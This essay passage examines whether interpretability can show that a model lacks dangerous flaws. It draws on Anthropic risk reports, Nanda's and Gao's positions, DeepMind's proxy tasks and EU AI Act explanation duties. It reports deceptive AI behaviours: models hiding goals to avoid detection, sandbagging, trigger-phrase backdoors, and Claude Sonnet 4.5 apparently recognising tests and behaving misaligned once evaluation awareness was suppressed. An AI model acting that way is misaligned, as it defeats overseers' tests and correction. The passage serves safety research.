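Absence claims appear mainly in Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) argues that its earlier models had no coherent dangerous goals, because such goals would have produced warning signs during heavy use. It concedes that a model could in principle stay harmless for months to avoid getting caught, but considers this very unlikely for those models. Anthropic says it is "further reassured" by a "limited amount" of investigation of the models' internals. Interpretability therefore adds some support to an argument that rests mostly on other evidence. This limited role seems appropriate, because interpretability methods can miss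 a pathway.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes the absence claim more explicit, stating that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". It supports this with experience of earlier models, attempts to train misaligned models deliberately, a review of the training process and an alignment assessment of the model. It treats misalignment that appears only in certain contexts separately, and lists as a limitation that it may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. The network with the trigger phrase is an example of such misalignment. *Risk Report* also argues that other safeguards would probably limit the harm if the company were wrong. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's commentary, adds that sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) is inherently hard to detect.

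### One layer of defence or full understanding?

Some researchers hope that interpretability will eventually support strong claims that a model lacks a particular flaw. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that if we could look inside models, we "might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks". A related argument is that a deceptive AI can easily say the right things but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes.

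Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to accept that argument. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) now holds that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing will make superintelligent systems highly reliable without a breakthrough. One reason is that proving a negative is hard. Researchers who find no circuit for deception may have missed one, and nobody knows whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough to rule deception out.

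Nanda still wants interpretability in the portfolio, because its mistakes may differ from those of other methods. Suppose that behavioural tests miss 10% of deceptive models and an internal test misses 20%. If the misses are unrelated, only 2% of deceptive models pass both. If every model that passes the behavioural tests also passes the internal one, the figure stays at 10%. Even a 2% miss rate is far from the 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe that Nanda tentatively suggests as the standard for high reliability. Combining the tests doesn't require a unique explanation, but it does require checking that they fail on different models.

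A reader of the post suggested a way around the problem of proving a negative. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, along with anything that might be hidden in it. The safety claim would then be about the smaller model instead of the original, and the unexplained parts could no longer affect what it does. Another reader replied that existing explanations account for no more than 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models they cover. A circuit can also behave differently once the rest of the model is removed, as GPT-2's three-edge IOI circuit probably does, so researchers would have to test the smaller model as a new system.

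Google DeepMind's team has changed its research to match this more modest view. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a move from complete reverse engineering towards "proxy tasks", which are measurable problems related to safety. The team recommends starting with the simplest method, such as prompting or a probe, and trying something more complicated only if that fails.

In the team's main example, Anthropic's existing alignment tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, apparently because the model recognised the tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. One such vector is enough to show that the original 0% was not a safe basis for trusting the model. But taking 8% as the true rate assumes that the vector changed only evaluation awareness, and different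 vectors can steer the same behaviour. Comparing several vectors, including random ones of the same length, would show how much the 8% figure depends on the choice of vector.

Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task means little unless it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed there but fail in real use. Both sides can cite a result from Google DeepMind, whose researchers expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features to cope better with new kinds of input and found that they generally didn't. The researchers conclude that proxy tasks are worthwhile, since they had learned little from six months of improving the autoencoders' own scores. Joshi and colleagues regard such failures as predictable, because the training data never determined which features should carry over. These positions are close in practice, since a proxy task that includes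 new kinds of input tests rival explanations against each other.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the more demanding goal of full understanding. Gao compares current methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which reveals little and can mislead, and full understanding to using a proper debugger. Full understanding would help most when two hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour, for example that a model is honest or that it is scheming. Gao also expects an alignment approach to survive changes in AI systems better if people know why it works. Gao acknowledges that full understanding may be impossible and that every current technique scores zero on the strictest available tests.

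The replies to Gao come closest to discussing multiplicity. One commenter argues that a perfect answer to any question about a model would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it. Weaker arguments might be enough, but the commenter has become less optimistic about them because of self-repair and attention heads that make the right answer less likely. Another commenter, a mathematician, asks what it would mean for safety if every small region of the data had its own valid explanation but no single explanation covered them all.

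A claim that a model lacks some mechanism, such as one for deception, could survive even if the explanations for different regions of its input space don't fit together. Each explanation would have to be complete and contain no such mechanism, and the regions would have to cover every input the model will receive, including any with a trigger phrase.

### What EU law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or to assess creditworthiness, to draw up technical documentation. Point 2(b) of Annex IV requires them to describe the "general logic" of the system and its algorithms, and point 2(e) requires them to assess which technical measures people need to interpret the outputs. Article 86(1) gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.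 Mahale quotes these passages from the consolidated text of July 2026, which includes that year's amendments.

As adopted in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most duties for high-risk AI systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

None of the quoted passages mentions circuits or requires an explanation to be unique. A provider could plausibly describe a system's general logic without a circuit, by saying what information the system receives, what it was trained to predict and how its output enters the decision, although Mahale calls mechanistic interpretability the obvious source for this documentation. A provider who includes a circuit should present it as an account that passed certain tests, and state as fact only what holds across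 the alternative explanations. In Mahale's study of GPT-2 small, claims derived from different analyses disagreed 73% of the time, so an unqualified statement that the early layers produce a behaviour would be hard to defend.

Article 86 calls for a different kind of explanation, such as which facts counted against someone who was refused a loan. Mahale also used the circuits to derive statements about which part of the input mattered, and even the vaguest version of these statements differed between the two analyses in 39.5% of pairs. A more direct method would be to run the system again with a higher income or smaller debts and see whether the decision changes. The resulting claim is about an effect and doesn't depend on choosing a circuit.

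Such tests can still miss causes. If low income and high debts are each enough for a refusal, correcting only one doesn't change the decision, and the lender might tell the applicant that neither mattered. The lender has to change both together to find the reasons, and a clear explanation would name both.
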